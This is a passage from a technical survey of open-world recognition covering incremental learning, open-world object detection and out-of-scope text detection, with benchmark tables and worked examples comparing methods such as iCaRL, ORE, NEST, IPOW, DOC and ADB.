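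Further training can give the network the features it lacks, but training only on new classes causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network can no longer recognise the old ones. The network can reduce its training errors by raising the new classes' scores for every input, because the training data contains no old examples that this would misclassify. The embeddings also change, so the old classes' stored means and classifier weights no longer match them.

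*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) trained a network on 100 classes of object, ten at a time. With ordinary training, the final network assigned every image to one of the last ten classes it had learned.

Their method, iCaRL, prevents most of this by keeping up to 2,000 old images, or 20 per class by the end. It uses them in three ways:

- **Replay** mixes the stored images into each new round of training.
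- **Distillation** penalises the network for changing the scores it gave to old classes before the update.
- **Recalculated means** come from running the stored images through the updated network, so they move with the embeddings. iCaRL then assigns each input to the nearest mean.

The table shows average accuracy over all stages. For comparison, a network trained on all 100 classes at once reached 68.6%.

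| Method | 2 classes at a time | 10 at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Without distillation | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
| Network's own scores instead of means | 36.6% | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| Distillation only, no stored images | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |

The more often the network changes, the more it depends on stored images and recalculated means. This matters for open-world recognition because new classes may arrive one or two at a time.

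The drone study shows the same effect. Liu and colleagues updated the classifier with 360 signals from the new classes. Without replay, accuracy was 98.7% on new classes and 0% on old ones. Replaying five stored signals from each of the 18 old classes returned accuracy on those classes to 100%, with 98.1% on new ones. Doubling the number of stored signals made almost no difference.

That recovery may be unusually easy. The update used training data of 512 numbers per signal, which suggests that only the classifier changed and the embeddings stayed fixed. The new classes also arrived all at once, and the researchers tested only one split of the drones into known and unknown.

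Replay may be unnecessary with a good pretrained network. Wang and colleagues' system stores no images, yet its final accuracy on aircraft was 64.6%, compared with 57.1% for iCaRL with 20 stored images per class and 63.4% for the best replay method they tested. *Class Incremental Learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Prototype Learning* (2023) also reports that a fixed network with prototypes outperformed leading replay methods, although those methods stored only five images per class.

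### Deep successors of NNO

*Online Open World Recognition* (2016) describes a version of NNO that keeps adjusting the distance matrix and the rejection threshold as examples arrive. DeepNNO, the method that Mancini and colleagues developed for their robot, retrains the whole network, using replay and distillation to limit forgetting. It also updates each class mean as a running average and adjusts the rejection threshold during training.

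One experiment compared DeepNNO with NNO on 50 known and 50 unknown object classes, starting with 20 of the known classes and adding the other 30 in stages. Both methods began with the same trained network, but only DeepNNO continued to update it. DeepNNO's accuracy was 9 points higher on average and almost 15 points higher after the last stage. When DeepNNO learned the new classes from web images instead, its average lead shrank to 3.5 points.

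Its threshold turned out to be a weakness. Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering*, tested several ways of setting thresholds on pictures of everyday objects, using the same network for all of them:

| Threshold | Known images rejected | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNNO's method | 84.4% | 98.8% |
| One radius per class, from training images | 83.0% | 98.6% |
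| One shared radius, from held-out images | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| One radius per class, from held-out images | 27.4% | 65.2% |

The first column counts only images that the network would otherwise have classified correctly. As expected, thresholds based on training images were far too strict, because even a new mug looked unlike the mugs the network knew. The last method enlarges a class's radius when one of its own held-out images falls outside and shrinks it when an image from another class falls inside. (The printed formula reverses these signs.) This method gave the widest gap between the two rejection rates, but it still missed a third of the unknown images.

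### How errors spread through the cycle

Even with the best threshold in that table, most of the pool could be false alarms. If one input in ten were unknown, about 79% of the rejected inputs would come from known classes.

False alarms can distort a new class. In the earlier example, NNO had prototypes at 0 and 4 and a radius of 3, and it learned a new class from inputs at 19, 20 and 21. Suppose the group also includes an unusual member of the second class, at 8. The new mean is then 17 instead of 20, and the new class covers only the space between 14 and 20. The system then rejects inputs at 20 and 21, two of the examples it learned the class from. Fontanel and colleagues expect wrongly labelled web images to shift class centres in the same way.

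In methods that estimate a covariance matrix, wrong examples also make a class look more spread out. Suppose a tenth of a class's examples belong to another class whose centre is six standard deviations away. If the system recalculates the mean and standard deviation, a limit of three standard deviations moves from 3 to about 6.8 original standard deviations from the original mean, so it includes the centre of the other class.

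Missed unknowns cause further errors if the system learns from its own answers. Suppose the second class has examples at 3 and 5, and an input from an unknown class arrives at 6. The system accepts it and adds it to the class, which moves the mean from 4 to 4.67. An input at 7.5, which the system would have rejected before, is now close enough to be accepted, and adding it moves the mean to about 5.4. The input at 2.5, which comes from the second class, is now closer to the first prototype, so the system misclassifies it.

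Replay can preserve these mistakes because later updates train on the stored examples with their wrong labels. To find the unknowns that the system accepted, people would have to check a sample of the accepted inputs as well as the rejected ones.

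## How does object detection handle objects nobody labelled?

The systems described so far give one answer for each input. An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, so it must find the regions that contain objects before it can determine whether those objects belong to known classes. In open-world object detection, the detector must also draw boxes around objects from unknown classes, label them "unknown", and learn the new classes once people have named them. K. J. Joseph and colleagues defined this task in 2021 and built the first system for it, ORE.

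### Unlabelled objects become background

ORE is based on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes several hundred regions that might contain an object, and the second gives each region a class or rejects it as background. During training, the program compares the regions with boxes people have drawn, measuring overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A region that overlaps no labelled box becomes an example of background.

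Training photographs also contain objects that nobody labelled. If giraffes are a known class and zebras are not, training treats a zebra next to a giraffe as background, like the grass around it. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, point out that this lowers the scores of unknown objects, because they get the same training target as empty regions.

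A detector can miss an unknown object by treating it as background or by giving it a known label. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced what happened to 15,704 unknown objects in a test of a detector that knew 20 classes. Its candidate boxes covered 67% of these objects with an IoU of at least 0.5. When the detector could only choose among known classes, it gave every covered object a known label. For example, it labelled 66% of trucks as cars.

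Adding a "not known" output almost eliminated these wrong labels, but the detector still found only 0.5% of the unknown objects. It keeps the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and nearly all of these were background. Background regions had a median "not known" score of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because a zebra looks somewhat like a horse while a patch of grass looks like no known class. A novelty score that works for whole images can fail in detection because the least familiar regions often contain no object.

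### What the metrics count

The two standard benchmarks split the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, across four tasks. In each task the detector gets labels for some new classes, and the classes not yet introduced count as unknown, so task 4 has no unknown classes.

- **M-OWODB** starts with the 20 classes of an older collection, PASCAL VOC, and mixes images from both collections.
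- **S-OWODB** uses only COCO and keeps related classes together, so that all the animals, for instance, arrive in Task 1.

For known classes, researchers report mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over recall levels for each class and then over all classes. For unknown classes, they mainly report unknown recall, the share of labelled unknown objects for which the detector draws a box marked "unknown" with an IoU of at least 0.5.

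Two other measures count confusion between known and unknown classes. Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that get a known label. Wilderness impact relates that number to the detector's other output. Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, give the formula

$$\text{WI} = \frac{FP_o}{TP_k + FP_k}$$

where $FP_o$ is the absolute open-set error, and $TP_k$ and $FP_k$ are the correct and incorrect detections of known classes when unknown objects are left out. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 known-class detections, 800 of them correct, and also gives known labels to 50 unknown objects. The wilderness impact is 0.05, and precision falls from 80% to 80% / 1.05, or about 76%.

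Neither measure gets worse when a detector treats an unknown object as background. *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) collects Task 1 results for M-OWODB. The detector RandBox had the lowest wilderness impact in those results, 0.024, but found only 10.6% of unknown objects.

Precision on unknown objects would also be useful, but the test images lack the labels needed to calculate it. COCO labels 80 classes, but a photograph may also show unlabelled objects such as a curtain or a ladder. If a detector correctly marks the ladder "unknown", the box would count as a false positive. The problem is worse in PASCAL VOC images, which have labels for only 20 classes.

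Recall has the opposite weakness because it ignores false boxes. As Zhang, Gao and colleagues note, a detector could find almost every unknown object by covering the image with a dense grid of boxes marked "unknown". Most methods therefore keep at most 100 boxes per image, but the public code for CROWD allows up to 10,000. Majee and colleagues, who developed CROWD, reported an unknown recall of 57.9% on Task 1 of M-OWODB and 69.6% on Task 3. When Lv, Zhang and colleagues reran CROWD with a limit of 100 in *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), recall fell to 42.9% and 34.7%.

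Zhao and colleagues propose two measures that separate finding an unknown object from classifying it. Unknown detection recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector locates, whatever class it assigns them. Unknown detection precision is the share of those located objects that it classifies as "unknown". Multiplying the two gives ordinary unknown recall. Despite its name, unknown detection precision ignores boxes that match no labelled object, so it does not solve the problem of missing labels.

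### ORE step by step

ORE creates its own training examples of unknown objects. The first stage of Faster R-CNN gives each region an objectness score, which estimates whether the region contains an object of any class. Among the regions that overlap no labelled object, ORE labels those with the highest scores "unknown". Researchers call such automatic labels pseudo-labels.

Next, ORE groups the embeddings of regions around prototypes, with one prototype for each known class and one for "unknown". Each prototype is a running average that moves as the network trains. For a region with embedding $z$ and class $c$, the loss is

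$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert + \sum_{i \ne c}\max\left(0,\ \Delta - \lVert z-\mu_i\rVert\right)$$

The first term pulls the region towards its own prototype $\mu_c$, and the others push it at least a distance $\Delta$ away from every other prototype. This is called contrastive clustering. The single "unknown" prototype has to represent zebras, refrigerators and parking meters, although these objects have little in common.

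ORE then uses an energy score to decide whether a detected object is unknown. If $g_i$ is the object's score for known class $i$, its energy is

$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{g_i}$$

Class scores of 8, 3 and 1 give an energy of about −8.0, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give about −2.7. High energy means no known class fits well. Joseph and colleagues used a held-out set to fit one Weibull distribution to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, instead of choosing a threshold by hand. ORE labels an object "unknown" if its energy is more likely under the distribution for unknown objects.

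When labels for new classes arrive, ORE trains on them and then replays a small balanced set of stored images to limit forgetting. *NEST* follows the same protocol, with 45,520 training images and 1,743 replay images for Task 2 of M-OWODB.

### The labelled unknowns

The energy step needs examples of unknown objects to fit the second distribution, and ORE took them from a validation set in which people had labelled those objects. Zhao and colleagues object that this breaks the rules of the task, since a detector should have labels only for known classes before testing. Heo, Park and Park (2026) also note this extra supervision in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*.

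Zhao and colleagues tested ORE with and without the energy step on their own benchmark. These are the Task 1 results:

| Detector | Unknown objects located | Share of those labelled "unknown" | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ORE without the energy step | 20.7% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| ORE | 20.4% | 38.0% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' detector | 21.2% | 42.9% | 9.1% |
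| Faster R-CNN trained with labels for all classes | 71.0% | 96.8% | 68.8% |

More than half of ORE's unknown recall depended on the energy step and its labelled unknowns. A larger problem, shown in the first column, is that ORE located no more unknown objects than an ordinary detector. It only labelled some of them differently. Zhao and colleagues' own detector, which checks proposed regions against an older method that groups patches of similar colour and texture, barely improved on this.

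Their benchmark follows five principles. Unknown classes appear in the test, the list of known classes grows from task to task, and only known classes have labels during training and validation. Test images should be completely labelled, and no image should appear twice. To follow these principles, they dropped PASCAL VOC from the test and removed 48 poorly labelled images from COCO's validation set. COCO's labels still cover only 80 classes, so objects outside those classes remain unlabelled in the test images.

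Most later papers kept using M-OWODB anyway. Heo and colleagues corrected duplicated annotations in it and reran two earlier detectors, PROB and OrthogonalDet. On Task 1, PROB's unknown recall rose from the published 19.4% to 28.3%, and OrthogonalDet's rose from 24.6% to 36.3%. These changes are larger than many of the gains reported for new methods, so M-OWODB figures from different papers may not be comparable.

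NEST's developers chose its settings without labelled unknowns by training a detector on 15 of the 20 known classes and measuring its recall on 700 objects from the other five.

### Scoring objectness separately

OW-DETR (Akshita Gupta and colleagues, 2022) replaced Faster R-CNN with a transformer detector. Such a detector starts with a fixed number of "queries", each of which produces one box and one label. Training matches each labelled object to one query and treats the rest as background. Among the unmatched queries, OW-DETR picks the boxes where the network's internal activations are strongest and labels them "unknown". Its unknown recall on Task 1 of M-OWODB was 7.5%, compared with 4.9% for ORE. Heo and colleagues object that such pseudo-labels often land on parts of known objects or on real background, so the detector trains on its own mistakes.

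PROB (Orr Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses no pseudo-labels. It fits a single normal distribution to the embeddings of labelled objects from all classes, and calculates objectness as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is an embedding's Mahalanobis distance from the centre. It then multiplies this by the probability of each class, including "unknown". A large distance here suggests background, whereas in the novelty scores described earlier it marks an input as unknown. An unknown object should lie fairly close to the centre, because it shares general features with known objects. PROB's recall on the same task was 19.4%.

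OrthogonalDet (Zhicheng Sun and colleagues, 2024) separates the two questions further by calculating objectness from the length of the embedding and class from its direction. Something can therefore score highly as an object without resembling a known class. OrthogonalDet reached 24.6%.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

CROWD builds on OrthogonalDet and chooses its pseudo-labels more carefully. It starts with about 500 proposed regions in an image, discards those with low objectness, and sets aside the ones that match known objects. From the rest, it marks the 30% that least resemble the known objects as background, then labels as "unknown" ten regions that differ from both the known objects and this background. A further training loss keeps each known class compact and separate from the unknowns. Most of the gain in recall came from the selection step. With no fixed limit of 100 boxes, two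 versions of that step alone raised OrthogonalDet's Task 1 recall on M-OWODB from 24.6% to 50.7% and 56.4%, while the loss alone left it at 25% or less.

IPOW, the detector in *Knowing the Unknown*, looks for attributes that different classes share, such as legs or wheels. A language model lists shared attributes of the known classes, and training adds unnamed ones. A region can count as an unknown object if it strongly shows any shared attribute, or if its embedding is hard to reconstruct from typical background.

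This leaves the risk that a horse passes as a cat because it has four legs. IPOW therefore checks whether the object has all of the attributes expected of a cat. Its corrected score for known class $j$ is

$$S_j = p_j\left(\prod_{k} a_k\right)^{\eta/n}$$

where $p_j$ is the original class probability, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ measure how strongly the object shows the $n$ attributes of the class, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The score for "unknown" is the strongest sign of an object multiplied by $1 - \max_j S_j$.

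Suppose a detector gives a horse a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and the horse's strengths for four cat attributes are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the correction lowers the score for "cat" to 0.42. If the strongest sign of an object is 0.9, the score for "unknown" is 0.52, so the horse counts as unknown. Without the correction, "cat" would score 0.9 and "unknown" 0.09. In Lv and colleagues' Task 1 test, adding shared attributes raised unknown recall from 23% to 45%. The correction left recall almost unchanged but lowered the absolute open-set error from 6,264 to 3,648.

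This fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which holds that unknown objects stand out because they lack familiar features. In detection, an unknown object has some familiar features, which separate it from the background, but lacks others, which separates it from the known classes.

DEUS, Heo and colleagues' detector, gives unknown objects their own part of the embedding space. It takes 128 fixed, evenly spread directions and assigns half to known objects and half to unknown ones. For an embedding $f$, each half gets a score

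$$s = \log \sum_i e^{w_i \cdot f}$$

where the $w_i$ are its 64 directions. Training pushes the known score above the unknown score for labelled objects, does the reverse for pseudo-labelled unknowns, and encourages low scores in both halves for background. In their ablation, this raised Task 1 recall on M-OWODB from 36.8% to 65.1%. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues believe from its description that DEUS, like CROWD, keeps a varying number of boxes per image, so some of that gain may come from extra boxes.

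*REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for systems that are not allowed to keep old images, for instance because the images are medical. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains small adapters, one set shared by all tasks and another added for each new task. Without replay, the embeddings of known objects spread out over time, so REAL-OW divides the squared Mahalanobis distance by a factor that grows with this spread. It trains 2 million weights, compared with about 40 million for other transformer detectors. It beat OrthogonalDet's published recall on M-OWODB by less than one percentage point on each task, a good result for a system that stores no images.

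NEST changes how the detector chooses its 100 boxes. A small added network, the ranker, predicts the IoU between each box and the object inside it, whatever the class. Training minimises the average difference between predicted and actual IoU, using only boxes with an actual IoU above 0.3. Without that limit, a box around an unlabelled zebra would count as bad, and the ranker would learn to give it a low score.

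With the ranker, the detector found 43.5% of the unknown objects in the Task 1 test, up from 0.5%. Most of that improvement needs no new network. The detector found 37.6% when the old ranking was reversed to put the boxes with the lowest "not known" scores first.

### Results by benchmark

The table shows unknown recall on Tasks 1, 2 and 3, using published figures except where Lv and colleagues reran CROWD.

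| Detector | M-OWODB | S-OWODB | Box limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9 / 2.9 / 3.9% | 1.5 / 3.9 / 3.6% | Varies or not stated |
| OW-DETR | 7.5 / 6.2 / 5.7% | 5.7 / 6.2 / 6.9% | Varies or not stated |
| PROB | 19.4 / 17.4 / 19.6% | 17.6 / 22.3 / 24.8% | Varies or not stated |
| PROB+OWOBJ | 23.6 / 23.8 / 25.1% | 22.3 / 28.7 / 30.9% | Varies or not stated |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6 / 26.3 / 29.1% | 24.6 / 27.9 / 31.9% | Varies or not stated |
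| REAL-OW | 25.5 / 26.9 / 29.6% | 24.9 / 29.8 / 33.3% | Varies or not stated |
| CROWD, rerun | 42.9 / 31.4 / 34.7% | 30.4 / 25.5 / 38.1% | 100 |
| NEST | 43.5 / 31.0 / 36.4% | 30.8 / 29.8 / 37.3% | 100 |
| IPOW | 50.1 / 41.9 / 46.3% | 34.7 / 32.6 / 44.3% | 100 |
| CROWD, as published | 57.9 / 53.6 / 69.6% | 50.5 / 41.7 / 49.6% | No fixed limit of 100 |
| DEUS | 65.1 / 66.2 / 69.0% | 68.7 / 62.9 / 60.7% | Apparently no fixed limit of 100 |

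PROB+OWOBJ, a 2025 extension of PROB, combines PROB's objectness score with pseudo-labels. DEUS's figures on M-OWODB also come from the corrected annotations, which gives it an advantage in comparisons with older results.

Even the limits of 100 boxes may differ, because NEST's limit includes known objects, while the caption to Lv and colleagues' results describes a limit on unknown boxes alone. IPOW has higher recall on all six tasks, but *NEST* does not compare against it, and nobody has run the two under identical conditions.

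The NEST paper also introduces a third benchmark, R-OWODB, which assigns the 80 COCO classes to tasks at random. On Task 1 of R-OWODB, NEST's recall was 42.5% and that of the strongest competitor, OrthogonalDet, was 14.4%, a relative gain of 195%. On Task 2 of S-OWODB, the relative gain was 4%, with NEST at 29.8% and the strongest competitor, PROB+OWOBJ, at 28.7%.

Most of this spread comes from the competitors' results. Across the nine tasks, NEST's recall ranged from 29.8% to 43.5%, while the best competing recall ranged from 13.2% to 31.9%. R-OWODB is new, so it had no published results. The team trained only RandBox and OrthogonalDet on it, not PROB+OWOBJ, the strongest competitor in the other case.

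NEST also uses more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects. To see how much this matters, the team kept only NEST's highest-ranked unknown boxes, matching the number that OrthogonalDet used:

| R-OWODB | Unknown boxes per image | OrthogonalDet | NEST, same number | NEST, all its boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 12.1 | 14.4% | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Task 2 | 20.8 | 13.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Task 3 | 53.1 | 22.8% | 37.2% | 40.9% |

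On Task 1, the lead shrinks from 28 percentage points to 6. Using more boxes is fair, since both detectors had 100 and NEST's mAP on known classes was only 1.3 points lower. But the adjusted figures better measure how well NEST picks out unknown objects, especially for a system where people must review every box marked "unknown". In the S-OWODB comparison, NEST's mAP was 2.6 points lower than that of PROB+OWOBJ, so its 1.1-point lead in recall is hardly an overall improvement.

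The highest achievable recall is also unclear. *REAL-OW* calls 32.9% an upper limit on Task 1 of M-OWODB, which is the recall of a transformer detector trained with true labels for the unknown objects. NEST and IPOW exceed it without those labels, so the limit applies only to that detector.

### From "unknown" to "unknown animal"

Many uses require more than knowing that an object is there. Zhang, Lu and Betz give the example of a self-driving car, which should wait for an unknown animal that may move but steer around an unknown obstacle that will stay still.

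NEST has a second part that assigns unknown objects to broader groups such as "animal" or "furniture". It represents each known class by a normal distribution and each group by a mixture of its members' distributions, widened to cover members absent from training. The model learns how much to widen the mixtures by repeatedly hiding a known class during training. If giraffes are hidden, the model should still assign a giraffe to "animal" based on the remaining animal classes, such as dogs.

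On Task 3 of R-OWODB, where every unknown object belonged to one of the known groups, NEST put 49.5% of the unknown objects it found into the right group. The best of four other methods reached 45.4% on the same detections. NEST gave 26.7% of all unknown objects, including those it missed, both a correct box and the right group.

The standard benchmarks test this ability poorly because of the order in which they introduce classes. S-OWODB introduces whole groups of related classes at once, so none of its unknown classes is related to a known one, and the only correct label for an unknown is "object".

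### Do text-prompted detectors make the task obsolete?

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as GLIP and Grounding DINO, find the objects in an image that a text prompt names. They learn from large collections of images and text, so a user can ask for zebras without supplying labelled zebras. Every "unknown" class in COCO has an everyday name. For a household robot or a photo search, a detector prompted with a few thousand common object names might find and name most of the objects that open-world detectors often miss. Adding a class would only require adding a word to the prompt, without retraining the detector or making it forget earlier classes.

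Some researchers already combine the approaches. One system, SKDF, trains an open-world detector on GLIP's predictions for a long list of class names. Other systems use text prompts to find objects of any class without naming each one.

Defenders of the open-world task reply that a prompt requires someone to know what to look for, and nobody can list everything that might fall off a lorry. Zhang, Lu and Betz say an open-world detector must find unknown objects "without any semantic specification". *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new type of destroyer in satellite images. The prompt "warship" might find it but would not reveal that it was new. Miller and colleagues' experiments with CLIP suggest that a longer list would not fully solve the problem, since adding labels worsened both accuracy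 and the rejection of unknowns.

Lv and colleagues add that these detectors have in effect already seen the benchmark's unknown classes during pretraining, and that they often do poorly on images unlike their training data. Having seen the classes makes comparing the two kinds of detector on COCO unfair, but it does not make a text-prompted detector less useful for finding zebras. Open-world detectors that start from a network pretrained on ImageNet have the same advantage to a lesser degree, although OW-DETR and REAL-OW use pretraining without labels to reduce it. IPOW itself represents its attributes with CLIP's text embeddings.

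*NEST*, *REAL-OW* and *Knowing the Unknown* all leave text-prompted detectors out of their main comparisons, so their results cannot show whether open-world or text-prompted detectors find more objects. The case for text prompts looks strong for common objects in ordinary photographs. Open-world detection still matters for objects that have no name yet or that nobody thought to ask for, but a benchmark of 80 everyday classes barely measures how well any detector finds them.

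## How well do the methods work on text?

The methods for whole images need little change to work on text, because a text classifier has no objects to locate. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and the same kinds of novelty score and threshold then apply. Costache and colleagues note in their survey that unknown classes have been studied much less in text than in images. Existing tests show that text from an unfamiliar source is easy to detect, but text that differs from the training data only in meaning is much harder.

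The results from 2017 to 2023 are of historical interest because they come from models far smaller than today's. The methods and datasets used to get them are still in use.

### A separate cut-off for each class

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, replaced softmax with a separate output for each class, using the sigmoid function:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_k}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for class $k$. The outputs don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. Each output learns to separate its class from the other known classes. DOC rejects a text if every output is below the cut-off for its class, and otherwise picks the class with the highest output.

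The usual cut-off is 0.5, but DOC sets a stricter one for classes whose training examples have outputs close to 1. It treats these outputs as the lower half of a normal distribution centred on 1 and estimates the standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The cut-off is the larger of $1 - 3\sigma_k$ and 0.5. For example, if three training examples have outputs of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the standard deviation is about 0.066 and the cut-off is about 0.80.

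The table shows the F-measure, averaged over the known classes and "unknown".

| Texts | Known classes | OpenMax | DOC, cut-off of 0.5 | DOC, fitted cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 25% | 35.7% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | 75% | 76.2% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Product reviews | 25% | 41.6% | 51.1% | 61.2% |
| Product reviews | 75% | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.6% |

Fitted cut-offs help most when the majority of test texts are unknown. When most are known, the extra false alarms can cancel out the benefit. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) describes the same trade-off. DOC's lead over OpenMax is harder to interpret because Shu and colleagues left OpenMax at its default settings, while Bendale and Boult had tuned it with examples of unknown classes.

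DOC also leaves open space unbounded. A sigmoid output keeps rising with the score, so a text far from all the training examples can still get an output near 1. A stricter cut-off shrinks the region where texts are accepted, but that region still extends without limit.

### Requests an assistant cannot handle

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which became a standard test. It contains 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, or tasks a user might want an assistant to do, such as transfer money or change the language. Another 1,200 queries are out of scope.

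Online workers wrote both the known-intent and the out-of-scope queries, so the two are similar in style. Some out-of-scope queries are failed attempts to write a query for a known intent, and others are responses to prompts about other topics. The differences can be small, as when sending a text to one's mother is a known intent but "create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope.

BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly classified 96.9% of queries from known categories. With a catch-all class trained on 100 out-of-scope queries, it detected only 40% of the out-of-scope test queries. Increasing the number of out-of-scope training queries to 250 raised this to 59%. Using a threshold on the softmax probability instead of a catch-all class detected 52%. The highest detection rate of any system was 66%.

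### A radius for each intent

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, drew a ball around the mean embedding of each known intent. Their method, adaptive decision boundary (ADB), labels a query unknown if it falls outside every ball, and otherwise assigns it to the intent with the nearest mean. ADB resembles NNO, but it learns a separate radius for each intent, using only queries from known intents.

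Let $d_i$ be the distance from training query $i$ to the mean of its class $y_i$, and $\Delta_{y_i}$ the radius of that class. The loss is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|d_i - \Delta_{y_i}\right|$$

Each query outside the ball pushes the radius outwards as strongly as each query inside pulls it inwards, so the loss is lowest when the radius equals the median distance from the centre. For distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, this radius is 3.

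A median radius would reject about half of the known queries, which would limit the F-measure on known intents to about 67%. But Zhang, Xu and Lin report up to 89%, so their training must have produced wider balls than the formula implies.

The next table shows accuracy when a quarter of the intents are known and "unknown" counts as a class. The last row shows a later method from *Open World Classification with Adaptive Negative Samples* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

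| Method | Banking queries | CLINC150 | Programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, threshold of 0.5 | 43.7% | 47.0% | 28.7% |
| OpenMax | 49.9% | 68.5% | 40.3% |
| DOC | 57.0% | 75.0% | 42.7% |
| ADB | 78.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Adaptive negative samples | 83.9% | 92.6% | 90.9% |

Rejecting every query would score about 75% on the banking and programming tests and 80% on CLINC150. Softmax, OpenMax and DOC all score lower, so they evidently rejected too few queries. Softmax used a fixed threshold and OpenMax its default settings, so the results in the table reflect the methods' thresholds as much as their scores. When three quarters of the intents were known, ADB beat the best other method in its paper by only 2.6 points on banking queries and CLINC150, and by 8.4 points on programming questions.

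Bai and colleagues argue that a ball poorly fits a class with an irregular shape. They instead train a yes-or-no classifier for each class, using artificial unknowns. For each training query, they search between 8 and 16 units away for the point that the classifier rates most likely to belong to the class, then train the classifier to reject it. This removes the need to tune a threshold, but someone still has to choose the distances.

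Researchers still use these three datasets, for example as the test data in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

### Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) took RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more varied text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to classify the known intents of CLINC150. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for softmax. At a detection rate of 95%, its false alarm rate was 6.8%, compared with 11.6% for softmax.

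These results suggest that the low detection rates in 2019 were partly due to the threshold. Larson and colleagues chose the softmax threshold that gave the best overall result on 3,000 known queries and 100 out-of-scope ones, so missed unknowns had little effect on the choice. RoBERTa is a better model than BERT, but even BERT with Mahalanobis distance detected 95% of out-of-scope queries at a false alarm rate of 10.9%.

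Podolskiy and colleagues also examined why Mahalanobis distance works. After fine-tuning, the 150 class means were nearly perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length. Known queries lay close to these means, so they varied mainly in about 150 directions, far fewer than the embedding has. Out-of-scope queries also varied in the remaining directions, where known queries hardly varied, so even a slight displacement there produced a high Mahalanobis score. Euclidean distance did much worse.

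Near unknowns remained difficult to detect. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the system wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as an example of it. Some other errors came from the dataset's labels. For example, CLINC150 labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope although weather is a known intent.

### New style or new meaning?

A text may be unfamiliar because of words that have nothing to do with its class. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, a change in meaning, from background shift, a change in style or source. A book review is a background shift for a classifier trained on film reviews to recognize positive opinions, because words such as "best" still indicate a positive opinion. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic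 shift.

Arora and colleagues compared two novelty scores. One was based on the largest softmax probability from RoBERTa. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

The perplexity scores come from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning on the known texts. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The table shows AUROC for some of the tests.

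| Known texts | Unfamiliar texts | Type of change | Softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Meaning | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Meaning | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Style or source | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Style or source | 57.5% | 98.7% |

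Softmax did better in both tests with new classes. Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 tests with a new style or source.

A classifier learns to ignore features that do not help it predict the class. In the earlier example with class means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), softmax depends only on horizontal position. If vertical position represents style, even a large change in style does not change the classifier's confidence. Perplexity depends on every word, so it reflects the change in style. But ordinary differences in wording can hide the effect of the few words that indicate a new topic.

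Detecting a change in style isn't always useful. The classifier trained on short film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of business reviews, slightly more than the 93.8% it achieved on short film reviews. Perplexity would have flagged most of the business reviews even though the classifier could handle them, and in open-set recognition such flags are false alarms.

Both scores also do poorly on some kinds of text. When people edited film reviews just enough to reverse the opinion, the AUROC was 64% for softmax and 54% for perplexity. In another test, Arora and colleagues used sentences with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. The AUROC of perplexity fell to 20%, far worse than guessing, because repetition makes a text easier to predict. They note that someone could use repetition to evade such a detector.

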